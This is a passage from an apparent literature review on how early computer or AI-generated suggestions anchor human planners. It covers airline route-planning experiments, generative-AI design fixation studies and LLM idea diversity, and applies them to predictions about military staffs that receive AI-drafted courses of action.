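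Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning a planning program before working on four cases. The program showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated the fuel and time for any route.

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. The sketching group drew routes by clicking on points, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival times. The request group could also tell the computer how much turbulence and rain they would accept and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The draft group had both tools, and the computer also showed them a finished route as soon as each case began, one that avoided all the forecast turbulence and rain. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept that route, keep the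 original or develop their own.

All the pilots worked through the cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded which route each pilot chose and whether he had worked out more than one kind of route in detail, for example one north of a storm and one south of it. The number of pilots out of ten who did each of these things was:

| | Sketching group | Request group | Draft group |
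|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out more than one kind | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the computer's side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: worked out more than one kind | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the computer's side of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |
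| Case 4: worked out more than one kind | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The sketching group never saw the computer's route, so their figures show how often pilots arrived at the same answer without it.

### Two sound drafts

In the first case, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland toward Chicago. All 30 pilots went north around it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed, which passed close to the storm as it turned back toward the destination. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, six stayed farther north in case the storm spread. Four of the ten also worked out a southern route, which none of the other 20 pilots did. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

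The pilots who took the computer's route were no worse off, because Layton and colleagues consider both northern routes reasonable. Two sketchers wasted some fuel by leaving the original route later than they should have. Some of the contrast in the first row of the table is to be expected, since someone drawing by hand is unlikely to draw exactly the computer's route. The extra safety margin is more informative, because the sketchers explained it aloud as they worked, talking about what would happen if the storm moved.

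In the second case, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a line of storms on either side. The southern storm looked smaller, but the winds made the northern side faster. Four sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. Only one pilot in the request group went south, and nobody in the draft group did.

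The computer clearly helped here, though it may have picked the side with the better wind by chance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same 30 pilots, states that the computer searched for the shortest acceptable route and that the two sides were nearly equal in length. Only three pilots in the request group checked the winds themselves, but the computer's route spared most of the group the consequences.

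### A poor draft

The researchers designed the third case around a weakness in the program, which treated the forecast as certain. For a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered over a large area, the program drew a route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. Storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two could have closed the gap. A more westerly route was safer, though it met moderate turbulence toward the end.

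One sketcher, three pilots in the request group and four in the draft group chose the poor route through the gap. Nine of the ten pilots in the draft group worked out another kind of route in detail, so at least three of the four who chose the poor route must have rejected an alternative on the screen rather than simply accepting what the computer gave them.

Layton and colleagues describe how one of them did this. He first compared the computer's route with the original one, before looking at the weather. Then he sketched a western route, but dropped it when he found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet on its last third. He went back to the computer's route and chose it. In the interview afterward, he said he would prefer the western route.

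A pilot in the request group found turbulence on his own western route, raised the altitude of that part of the flight to avoid it, and kept the route. The aircraft could climb to 33,000 feet, so the pilot in the draft group could probably have done something similar instead of giving up because of the turbulence.

Several pilots in the draft group rejected the alternative for a single fault, without comparing the two routes as a whole, and returned to the computer's route by default. They showed no sign of asking what would happen if the storms beside that route grew. Similarly, someone whose travel agent has recommended a hotel might look up a second one, see that it has no parking, and book the first without checking whether the first has parking.

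For this reason, the number of pilots who explored alternatives is a poor guide to how well they thought. The comparison between the groups is also uneven, because the researchers counted the computer's draft as one of the kinds of route a pilot had explored. Pilots in the draft group needed to add only one more kind, while pilots who sketched their own routes had to build two. The draft group's higher count, nine against five, therefore doesn't show that the draft made pilots more curious.

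Sketching didn't guarantee a good plan either. The sketcher who flew through the gap chose that route without any suggestion, by picking at each point whichever next point was farther from the nearest storm. He never compared going east with going west overall, and he too said afterward that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher went east around the entire storm system, which took 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route.

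The fourth case showed no clear effect. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots had to avoid a single storm near Dallas. Passing it to the north saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north, and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind. The computer proposed the northern route, which seven pilots in the draft group and five in each of the other groups chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues suggest that the draft mattered less because there were far fewer plausible routes. They put more weight on the disagreement within every group about whether saving a little fuel was worth the risk.

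### Building a route one leg at a time

Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation because it is only a name for the result. Instead, they describe what the pilots were looking at, drawing mainly on the first case.

Participants who sketched their own routes had to build them one leg at a time. North of the storm, they had to decide whether to keep flying east or start turning south toward the destination. When they zoomed in on the area, they could see that the southern turn passed close to where the storm was predicted to be an hour later. The choice depended on an uncertain forecast, so it was natural to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of them took the wider path.

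The other pilots never had to make that choice, because the computer gave them the whole route at once. They checked it on a map of the entire country, and at that scale it visibly went around the storm. They also compared its fuel and time with those of the original route and found it better on both, but neither check could reveal the plan's main uncertainty.

For example, a man who plans a drive across town with a paper map has to choose each road. When he considers the road beside the stadium, he may remember that there is a game tonight. If his phone plans the whole route, he sees that it takes 25 minutes and sets off. He knows about the game in both cases, but only choosing the roads himself gives him a reason to think of it.

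The researchers had predicted in general terms that a finished route would make pilots think less about the forecast, but they had not foreseen that the sketchers would take a wider path in the first case. They concluded that they, like the pilots in the draft group, had not thought enough about how uncertain the weather was.

This explanation is related to the attention loop in the chess studies, because in both cases people miss something by never looking closely at the part of the problem that contains it. But the chess players kept returning to the details of their first idea, while the pilots hardly examined the details of the computer's route. Layton and colleagues also had no eye tracker, so they relied on what the pilots said and which displays the pilots opened.

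The display data only partly support the account. In the first case, all ten sketchers opened the map of airways because they couldn't draw a route without it. Nine of the ten pilots in the request group also opened it, as did five in the draft group. Yet nine of the ten in the request group took the computer's route, so having the details on the screen was evidently not enough. Layton and colleagues can answer that the detail has to appear while the pilot is choosing the next leg. That fits the data, but they didn't test it separately.

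The sketcher who flew through the gap also shows that a pilot who plans leg by leg can lose sight of the whole route. Planning this way seems to bring out local dangers, while a finished route makes it easier to compare totals such as fuel and time. In the first two cases, the pilots who could get a route from the computer benefited because it was good at finding efficient routes. In the third case, some of them also accepted the computer's assumption that the forecast was right.

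### What ten pilots per group can show

Smith and colleagues open their report with the finding that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four of ten pilots with that design and one of ten with the other. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this result. By Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. With only ten pilots per group, the 40 percent result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, and the 10 percent result with a true rate as high as 45 percent.

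If the true rates were 40 and 10 percent, researchers would need about 32 pilots in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the difference was real. Its results in the first case are much firmer, but the computer's route in that case was sound.

The order of the cases raises a second doubt. Pilots in the draft group saw the poor route after the computer had given them two good ones. Some may have trusted the computer for that reason, as Luchins's participants trusted a formula that had worked before. Varying the order between pilots would have shown whether a poor draft has the same effect when it comes first.

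The study is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems. If seeing a route at the very start were the crucial factor, the draft group should have followed the computer noticeably more often than the request group, which chose when to ask. The two groups chose the computer's route or side almost equally often in the first three cases and differed by only two pilots in the fourth. However, some pilots in the request group asked early, including one who asked in the third case after only a brief look at the weather. The comparison suggests that having a finished route available changed the pilots' choices, but it doesn't show that an unrequested route is worse than a requested one.

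The routes the request group received also depended on what they asked for. The program treated the forecast as exact, so in the third case a pilot who asked for no turbulence and no rain got the route through the dangerous gap, while one who allowed a little of each got the safer western route.

The researchers found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and their commercial flying experience, which ranged from 1,200 to 28,000 hours. With so few people, they could have missed one.

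### The same experiment with dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) had already run an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Dispatchers are a useful comparison with pilots because they do much of this planning without also having to fly the aircraft.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on work with 57 pilots and dispatchers. It concludes that a suggestion shown early, while people are still making their own assessment of a problem, can change how they understand the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them toward a poor decision.

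Engineers call a program "brittle" if it can work well in the situations its designers foresaw but fail badly in others. Designers may overlook some situations or deliberately simplify the problem to save time or money. The usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. Smith's conclusion casts doubt on that safeguard, because the program's suggestion can influence the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

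Adding the dispatchers strengthens the evidence, but less than a separate experiment would. The 30 pilots are the same people as before, and dividing 57 people among three versions leaves about 19 per version. The dispatchers also worked through the same cases, so the claim about poor drafts still rests on one arrangement of storms over Texas. Testing a second poor draft with a different fault would have strengthened the evidence more than adding a few more participants.

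Layton and colleagues thought designers could reduce the problem by having the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. The computer could also warn of a route that came too close to a developing storm, or refuse to suggest it. But they cautioned that people might fixate on the routes they were given and miss a better one. They didn't test any of these ideas.

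### A shorter route that the computer couldn't find

A more recent experiment comes closer to Luchins's two-solution problem. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, asked eight helicopter pilots to fly to a series of targets in a simulator, avoiding circles of bad weather on a map and covering as little distance as possible. Each pilot used three displays. One showed only the map and the direct distances. The second also suggested the shortest safe route the computer could find. The third marked all the safe places to turn and showed how much distance each would add, but left the choice to the pilot.

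The computer could consider only routes with a single turn between targets. On one course, it therefore gave pilots a safe route around the outside of two patches of bad weather, although a shorter, better route with two turns ran through the gap between them.

All eight pilots found the gap with the plain map, seven found it with the display that marked the turning points, and only two found it with the suggested route. The plain-map result shows that finding the shorter route was well within the pilots' ability, as the one-solution problem did for the chess players. The pilots did worse with the suggested route even though that display also contained everything on the plain map.

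On another course, a new patch of bad weather appeared that the computer didn't take into account. Its suggested route now ran through the patch, and the shortest way around was on the opposite side. Four of the eight pilots kept to the side the computer had suggested and added a detour around the patch. With the other two displays, six and seven of the eight chose the shorter side. This difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests. But the four pilots who added a detour knew the suggestion was wrong, and they still repaired it when they could have started again.

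The mistakes also affected how well pilots judged their fuel. After the new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots in that analysis wrongly believed they had enough fuel for the next leg, and all three had taken the longer way around. Nobody made this mistake with the plain map. But no pilot followed a bad suggestion into the weather itself. Pilots corrected the more dangerous and visible faults more often, which agrees with how chess players dealt with familiar moves that were blunders.

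Pilots nevertheless preferred the display with the suggestion, especially when new weather had made the suggestion wrong. Most didn't realize they had chosen a worse route, though one said during a flight, "I think through the middle would have been faster." Users' opinions of a planning tool may therefore be a poor measure of whether it helps them. The airline pilots had liked their program too, and one compared it to "delegating responsibility."

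The study had only eight pilots, fewer than each of Layton and colleagues' groups, but each pilot used all three displays, in an order that varied from pilot to pilot. Neither differences in skill between groups nor a fixed order can therefore explain the result. The larger limitation is that the pilots were flying by hand as they planned. Controlling a helicopter takes constant attention, so they had a strong reason to accept a ready-made route. Someone planning at a desk has more attention to spare, although the pilots in the 1994 study still favored the computer's route in a desk-like task.

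### Information before a recommendation

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two ways for AI to help pilots in an emergency. Usually, the system recommends a decision when something goes wrong, which leads pilots to reason backward from the recommendation to whether it is acceptable. Continuous support instead helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, and it gives no recommendation, to avoid biasing them.

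In a study with 32 professional pilots, continuous support helped them reason forward from the situation and think beyond the limits of the system. Adding recommendations to this support sped up their decisions but could disrupt their forward reasoning. This agrees with the leg-by-leg account, in which pilots noticed more when they had to work through the situation before they had an answer. Faster decisions aren't necessarily better, though, and the helicopter pilots show how easily someone can confidently reach a worse one.

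Airlines now use similar tools in daily work. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from Flyways, a route-planning program, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. This rate isn't really comparable to the nine in ten pilots who took the computer's route in the first case of the 1994 study, because Flyways sends its suggestions while a dispatcher is already planning a route, and many are small improvements, such as a slight change of course that saves seven minutes. The rate also doesn't show how many of the rejected suggestions were good. Still, it is evidence that professionals don't accept a computer's route simply because it appears on their screen.

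Other tools start from a finished plan. Aircraft IT (2025) describes one that creates the entire flight plan automatically and runs the safety, compliance and suitability checks. Dispatchers used to do the suitability checks by hand, so the automation saves them a great deal of time. A computer is probably more reliable than a tired dispatcher at checking a known rule. But if Layton and colleagues are right, working through the details by hand also gave dispatchers chances to notice problems that no rule covered, and a tool that does both the planning and the checking removes many of those chances.

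## Fixation experiments with generative AI

The flight-planning programs worked out routes from a map and a forecast. Generative AI produces text or pictures from the user's written request, so users help determine which examples they see. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether such a system reduces or increases designers' fixation on an example.

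### Sketching a chatbot with an image generator

Sixty people with some experience in visual design, many of them students, had twenty minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. All first saw an example robot that the researchers had drawn with 14 distinctive features. Twenty then worked without further help as the baseline group, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, which makes four pictures from a written prompt. In most fixation experiments the baseline group doesn't see the example, but here it did, so comparing the groups shows how much each tool added to the fixation caused by the example.

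Two raters counted the robot's features in every sketch. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical sketch contained about 24 percent of these features without a tool, 33 percent with image search and 35 percent with Midjourney. That is a little over three features without a tool and nearly five with either one. Neither increase is likely to be due to chance. But the difference between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the extra copying may come from looking at pictures of any kind rather than from AI.

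According to the paper's summary, AI users also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. The AI group drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third, and it no longer trailed the baseline group once the researchers accounted for the time spent on prompts. They estimated an 86 percent probability that AI reduced variety. Originality fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call negligible.

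The prompts help explain the copying, since people who had just seen a robot asked for robots. Two-thirds of the 117 prompts contained words from the design brief or words for robots, and 44 percent of the resulting pictures showed humanoid robots much like the example. The more of the example's features the latest pictures had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the pictures caused the copying, since someone who has already decided on a robot will both ask for one and draw one. But one participant said that he would "just kind of copy it and then tweak it."

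Some participants fixated on the AI's pictures instead of the robot, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar versions of a woman's face, all close to what Midjourney had produced. These sketches shared few features with the robot, so they would score low on fixation. Another participant began with "dragon," worked through eight sets of pictures and ended with an abstract design unlike the robot, so not everyone who used the tool fixated on one idea.

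### Why another study found less fixation

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two larger experiments that led to nearly the opposite conclusion. In one, 192 students, 84 of them design majors, made posters to promote a rural county. In the other, 120 professional designers made advertisements for a local farm product. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use an image generator for brainstorming, for finishing the design, for both or for neither.

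Professionals who brainstormed with AI tried 3.7 ideas on average, compared with 1.9 for those without it. The students also tried more ideas with AI, and in both experiments expert judges rated the early work done with AI as more novel. The paper concludes that AI reduces fixation during brainstorming.

Neither measure shows this directly. A count of ideas doesn't show how many kinds there were, and the researchers didn't count features copied from the sample posters the students had seen. The judges may also have responded to the quality of the pictures rather than the ideas. Among the students, AI nearly doubled the ratings for visual complexity. *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people rated advertisements made with AI as more creative and unconventional, but no more useful. That study didn't measure copying either.

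Time may explain part of the disagreement. Participants sketching chatbots had twenty minutes with or without a tool, so writing prompts left less time for drawing. In the other experiments, designers could take longer, and the professionals with AI spent about twelve more minutes brainstorming, which may account for some of their extra ideas.

Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. AI raised the novelty ratings both in the experiment with students, who used an older model than Midjourney V4 (Stable Diffusion 1.1), and in the experiment with professionals, who used a newer one (Midjourney V6.1).

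Designers with AI tried more ideas than those without it, but most in both groups kept only one. A staff that must give its commander three courses of action would gain little from trying four ideas if it still developed only one.

*Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bordas and others in which people used ChatGPT 3.5 to think of ways to protect an egg dropped from ten meters. They came up with more ideas but fixated on particular solutions. This fits the older finding that examples can make ideas more novel while reducing the number of kinds of ideas people produce.

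AI was less helpful to experienced designers who were given it only to finish their work. Professionals with AI took about 15 minutes longer than those without it and made more revisions, with no clear gain in quality. The researchers attribute this to the Einstellung effect, because the tool disrupted the designers' usual methods. But the designers may have been repairing faults in the AI's pictures, which a count of revisions can't rule out.

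### Starting alone and working from rougher material

Users can also think for themselves before turning to the AI. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared 30 writers who used a language model from the start with 30 who first developed ideas alone. The ideas of those who used it from the start were closer to the model's, with an average similarity score of 0.90 versus 0.65. They also wrote fewer ideas (3.9 versus 5.6), though that difference could be due to chance.

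Working alone first seems to have kept the writers' ideas more their own, but the variety of ideas did not differ clearly between the groups. Part of the benefit is automatic, because an idea written down before the model's answer appears can't be a copy of it. Both groups used AI, so the study doesn't show how either would have done without it.

The finished look of AI-generated examples may be another obstacle. Seven professional designers at a large car company told Lin and colleagues that AI-generated designs looked "too complete" to build on, and that they often had to either accept a design or discard it entirely. The researchers built a tool that turns generated images into rough sketches and suggests analogies, such as a tortoise for a protective car. Users rated it above a standard image generator for inspiration and exploration, but the study can't separate the effect of the sketches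 from that of the analogies.

*NexusAI* (2026) applies a similar approach to text. Its software breaks a language model's suggestions into parts that users can make more abstract and recombine. In a test with 14 people, they explored possible designs better with it than with a baseline tool. An officer could similarly separate an AI draft's purpose, such as protecting the battalion from air defenses, from its use of artillery.

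Without such help, people may keep the AI's basic structure. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), participants designing health displays often changed elements, asked for additions or corrected features instead of starting over with a different kind of display. People may treat their own first drafts the same way, as the beginning engineers did with their coffee cups and bicycle racks.

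### When the model repeats itself

In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) claim that the AI system itself also fixates. They define this as a restricted exploration of possible designs that leads to repetitive or constrained results, and they point to unbalanced training data, how models process information, and poorly written prompts as causes. "Fixation" is an analogy here, since a model can repeat itself for reasons unrelated to human habit.

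In one experiment, ten novice designers created office chairs using GPT-4o for text and Midjourney for pictures. One designer wanted a soft, cozy chair inspired by a cloud, but the text model kept describing sleek technology offices, apparently because "cloud" also refers to cloud computing. The image model often put a new surface on an ordinary chair without changing its structure. Nearly all the designers pasted the text model's words into the image generator unchanged, so the narrow ideas in the text became the starting point for the images.

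Chen and colleagues compared the 96 resulting designs with 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest. They found that 67 percent of the descriptive words in the AI set did not appear in the contest set, while 78 percent of the contest set's words did not appear in the AI set. Because the two sets share 86 words, the longer list automatically has the higher percentage of unshared words, but Chen and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the human designs were more diverse. The Midjourney pictures were also more alike in shape, color and texture, but they came from only ten novices, whereas the contest entries presumably came from many more designers.

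Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) provide a better test in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, and gave GPT-4o the same request in 99 separate sessions. They sorted every idea by its type of exercise or health goal, the psychological need it served and its physical form, using 28 categories in all. In another condition, they told the model to answer as a different ordinary person in each session, such as a retired politician.

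| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New categories added per idea within a session | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Categories covered by ten participants' first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Different combinations of categories in all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 208 |

Within a session, GPT-4o repeated itself about as much as people did. Each idea could add up to three new categories, but both GPT-4o and people fell far short of that maximum. Even randomly chosen ideas would repeat some categories, so fixation can't account for the whole shortfall.

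The larger difference was between sessions, because GPT-4o tended to begin from similar starting points each time and people did not. For example, two sisters might separately ask a chatbot what to give their mother and both get a photo book as the first suggestion. Each list might look varied, but the sisters would have had more ideas to choose from if they had asked two friends.

The ideas from a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, were no more varied within a session and less varied between sessions. Ten of its first ideas covered an average of only 4.2 categories, compared with three for ten identical ideas. Better models therefore don't necessarily offer more varied starting points.

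Instructions can reduce a model's fixation. When Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write ten short ideas, make them bolder and more distinct, and then expand them, it added 1.35 new categories per idea. A similar procedure didn't help people. The comparison isn't exact, because people had to make each idea different from its own first version, while the model had to make its ideas different from one another.

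De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, explain how a model's repetition could add to its user's fixation. The model produces typical ideas, and reading them makes other ideas harder to recall, much as seeing some state names makes it harder to recall the rest. De Freitas and colleagues expect this mainly when people adopt the model's output without much thought.

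Suppose an officer asks a model for three ways to get past enemy air defenses, and all three use artillery. He may assume the list covers the possible approaches and stop looking for others. If a colleague asks the same model in a fresh session and also gets artillery, the two officers may treat the agreement as independent support. Some evidence supports each step of De Freitas and colleagues' account, but these experiments didn't test whether a more repetitive model makes its users more fixated.

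### From short ideas to a complete plan

No participant in these experiments read a complete operational plan before starting work. Most asked the AI for pictures or short ideas, and could ask again within seconds if they disliked the result. An AI-drafted plan contains a timeline, assigned units and reasons for its choices. Those details could make the plan harder to set aside, as the car designers found with finished pictures, but they also give officers more to check and reject.

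The tasks also differ from military planning. A chatbot character doesn't have to defeat an enemy, so a designer can keep copying a robot without discovering that the design fails. Officers know their doctrine and have to defend a plan before a commander, so they might question a draft more than a student questions a picture. The professional designers are the participants most like officers in that respect, but their experiment didn't measure copying from an example.

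The experiments also don't show that an AI-made example fixates people more than the same example made by a person. In the chatbot experiment, a person drew the robot, and pictures from Google increased copying nearly as much as pictures from Midjourney. A fair comparison would give one group an AI-written plan and another an equally detailed plan written by an experienced officer.

Of these findings, the one about prompts may apply most directly to military planning. Participants who took words from the brief got pictures close to the example they already had. An officer who pastes an entire operation order into a chatbot gives it even more of the existing problem description. If the order's writers assumed an artillery attack, the draft may repeat that assumption in a more polished form.

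Most of these experiments were single sessions of less than an hour, so they can't show whether a staff would recover from fixation over two days of planning. Most also used models that are now outdated. Today's models may write sounder plans, which would give officers fewer obvious faults to react to. The results for GPT-5.6-sol are a reason not to assume that those plans will also be more varied.

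## What the findings predict for a staff that sees a complete AI plan early

A hypothetical brigade has two days to cross a river and take a road junction six kilometers beyond it. An enemy battalion holds the far bank. The brigade has assault boats, artillery, one floating bridge and enough helicopters for one landing. A road bridge is still standing fifteen kilometers downstream. Only a few enemy soldiers guard it, but the brigade's staff doesn't know that yet.

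The officers' planning tool gives them a complete COA before they have sketched anything. Infantry cross the river at night, by boat, at a bend in the north, while smoke and artillery cover them. Engineers assemble the floating bridge there before dawn, and the tanks drive over it. The plan is sound, but the staff still has to write two more COAs.

### Seven ways across

The next two COAs can differ from the draft in many details but in only a few basic ways. The first troops can reach the far bank by boat, by helicopter or by rushing the road bridge. The brigade can make one crossing, make two at once by the same means, or make one while a feint (a fake attack) draws the enemy elsewhere. That gives nine combinations, but the brigade can't land helicopters in two places and only one bridge is standing, so seven kinds of COA remain.

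Plans that differ only in site, hour or leading battalion are versions of the same kind. The number of kinds also depends on the rule for which differences count. An officer who treats a feint as a detail would find four kinds instead of seven, so a researcher would have to settle the rule before reading any plans.

Here is how a fixated staff and a more varied one might complete the set:

| COA | First troops cross by | Where and how | Tanks cross by |
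|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft | Boat | One crossing, at the bend | Floating bridge |
| Fixated staff's second | Boat | One crossing, two kilometers upstream | Floating bridge |
| Fixated staff's third | Boat | One crossing, at the bend, two hours earlier with another battalion leading | Floating bridge |
| Varied staff's second | Helicopter | One landing, near the road junction | Floating bridge |
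| Varied staff's third | Rush over the road bridge | One crossing downstream, with a feint at the bend | Road bridge |

On a slide, each of the fixated staff's three COAs would have its own arrows, name and timeline, and a hurried reviewer might accept them as distinguishable. Yet they cover only one of the seven kinds. If enemy artillery sinks the floating bridge, all three would leave the infantry on the far bank without tanks, while the varied staff's third COA would still work.

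A staff that never saw a draft might also write three boat crossings, so one staff's plans can't show that a draft caused fixation.

### Copied parts and missing kinds

Features of the AI draft should appear more often in the staff's second and third courses of action than in the plans of staffs that never saw the draft. This prediction has the strongest support, which comes from randomized experiments on design fixation.

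Almost any staff would cross at night and use smoke, so overlap with the draft on those points would mean little. A researcher should count only the choices that a competent staff could have made differently, mainly the bend, the boats and the single crossing. One good test would give half of the staffs a draft that uses boats and the other half an equally sound draft that uses a helicopter landing. If each half's later plans leaned toward the draft it had read, doctrine couldn't explain the difference, because all the officers know the same doctrine. The prediction would be wrong if both halves used boats equally often.

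The researcher should also score the crossing site separately from the means of crossing, because a staff could avoid the bend and still cross by boat. The Cambridge students who saw a telescoping bicycle likewise avoided telescoping but kept drawing bicycles.

A staff that sees a draft early should also produce fewer kinds of COA than a staff without one. The meta-analysis of design studies supports this, though the size of the drop is uncertain. Three COAs can cover only one, two or three kinds, so a difference would be hard to detect. The prediction fails if staffs with a draft cover as many kinds on average as staffs without one, with the draft itself included in the count.

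Plans could also vary less from one staff to another. Ten brigades that plan the same crossing with the same tool may all begin at the bend, even if each then explores as widely as before. *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in weapons buying. Eight AI models were given a scenario based on a real missile program, and in 96 percent of 240 runs they chose to develop the missile in a single step. The real program had taken that approach and was cancelled in 2004. Of 31 human professionals who answered the same scenario, 77 percent chose to develop the missile in increments, and their answers were spread almost evenly over the available strategies.

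Last's result suggests that a staff worried about a single draft may not gain much variety by asking for more drafts, even from different models. The result comes from choosing a strategy from a short list, though, which is a different task from devising a river crossing.

### Where officers look and what they catch

An intelligence officer with ten drone flights to assign could spread them along the whole river. The chess results suggest that after reading the draft, he would send most of them to the bend and still believe the staff had considered the whole river. Nobody would then learn that few soldiers guard the road bridge.

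The evidence that search narrows is fairly good for individuals, since it comes from both chess and water-jar problems. The evidence that people misjudge their own search is much weaker because it comes from only a handful of chess players. Both concern where one person looks over a few minutes, whereas a staff searches for information for hours and several people help decide where to look.

The airline pilots' behavior suggests a different outcome. Those given a finished route often looked at it only on a map of the whole country. A staff with a draft might likewise send few drones anywhere, because the plan already seems complete.

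To test the prediction, a researcher could plot every request for reconnaissance that a staff makes before choosing a plan, then ask the officers how widely they had looked. Later requests wouldn't count, because once the commander has chosen the bend, concentrating on it is sensible and isn't evidence of fixation. The prediction would be wrong if staffs with a draft searched as much of the river as staffs without one, and the part about the officers' beliefs would be wrong if they knew how narrow their search had been.

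A plausible but inferior draft is likely to mislead a staff more than a plainly bad one. If the draft sent tanks over a bridge that could carry only trucks, the brigade's engineer would object within minutes and the staff would start again. But if it needed the floating bridge when another brigade had already booked it, the officers might spend the evening improving the boat schedule instead of starting again.

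*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a similar case from a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o. The organizers at first discouraged the players from using AI because of their experience with earlier games, and the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organizers allowed it. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes of play to realize this, and even then one of them relied on the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

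Wilcox and Metcalf say the plan anchored the team, but call their evidence anecdotal. They describe no comparable team that planned without AI, and such a team might have missed the shortage too. The player's remark sounds more like trust in the machine than an inability to think of anything else.

The experimental support for this prediction is moderate because the chess studies differ on how reliably players reject a bad familiar move. The prediction would be wrong if staffs that received the plainly bad draft stayed as close to it as staffs that received the plausible draft stayed to theirs.

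### Long drafts and repeated ones

The tool could describe the crossing in one paragraph or in twelve pages with a minute-by-minute schedule for the boats. The long version should lead the staff to record fewer alternatives and develop each more fully, as the Cambridge students did after seeing a finished drawing.

Staffs with the twelve pages would put fewer one-line ideas on the whiteboard early in planning than staffs with the paragraph. If they put up as many, the prediction fails. It is one of the weaker predictions, because the pattern appeared in only two of three data sets and those studies didn't vary the example's length. Fewer alternatives wouldn't always be a loss, since a staff can't wargame a one-line idea.

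A run of successful drafts could also build a habit, as the water-jar results suggest. If the tool has proposed boats in five exercises and the boats worked each time, the officers may look for stronger motors before they consider the road bridge, even when a flood has made the current too fast for boats.

A fair test would compare three groups: staffs whose five earlier AI drafts all worked and all used boats, staffs whose five drafts all worked but were of different kinds, and staffs new to the tool. If only the first group got stuck on boats, the cause would be habit. If the second group got stuck just as often when the tool proposed a boat plan, the cause would more likely be trust in the tool. If neither group did worse than the newcomers, the test would show no effect from earlier use of the tool.

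Judging by Crooks and McNeil's students, five exercises may make boats the staff's usual preference without making the road bridge hard to find.

### When a draft improves the plan

A sound draft should also help a staff that would otherwise have planned badly. Airline pilots who were given a route by the computer avoided several inefficient routes, and designers who copied more from an example tended to produce better solutions. Only this prediction has direct support from an experiment on military personnel.

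In *Weasel*, a study from the early 2000s, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder asked 18 members of the US Army and Air Force to list the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. Their program, also called Weasel, generated every arrangement that fit a set of rules and assumptions about the enemy. Two people with Army experience then scored the lists from 1 to 10. The 13 participants with less than six years of service did significantly better with Weasel's help, and their scores were then no longer measurably below those of the five experts, whose scores didn't clearly change. Five experts are too few to show that the two groups were equal with the program, but the less experienced participants improved enough to make their gain convincing.

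In one of the three scenarios, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches. The average score didn't fall, but some participants left out the same arrangements. The paper gives their number as three in one sentence and five in the next, and says that three of the five were experts. Only one person left them out when working by hand. These numbers are too small to confirm an effect, but they suggest that expertise gave little protection.

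Writing a list before seeing Weasel's didn't help either. Four of the five people who repeated the omission had already written their own list. People wrote first in two of the three procedures, so four out of five is about what we would expect if the order made no difference.

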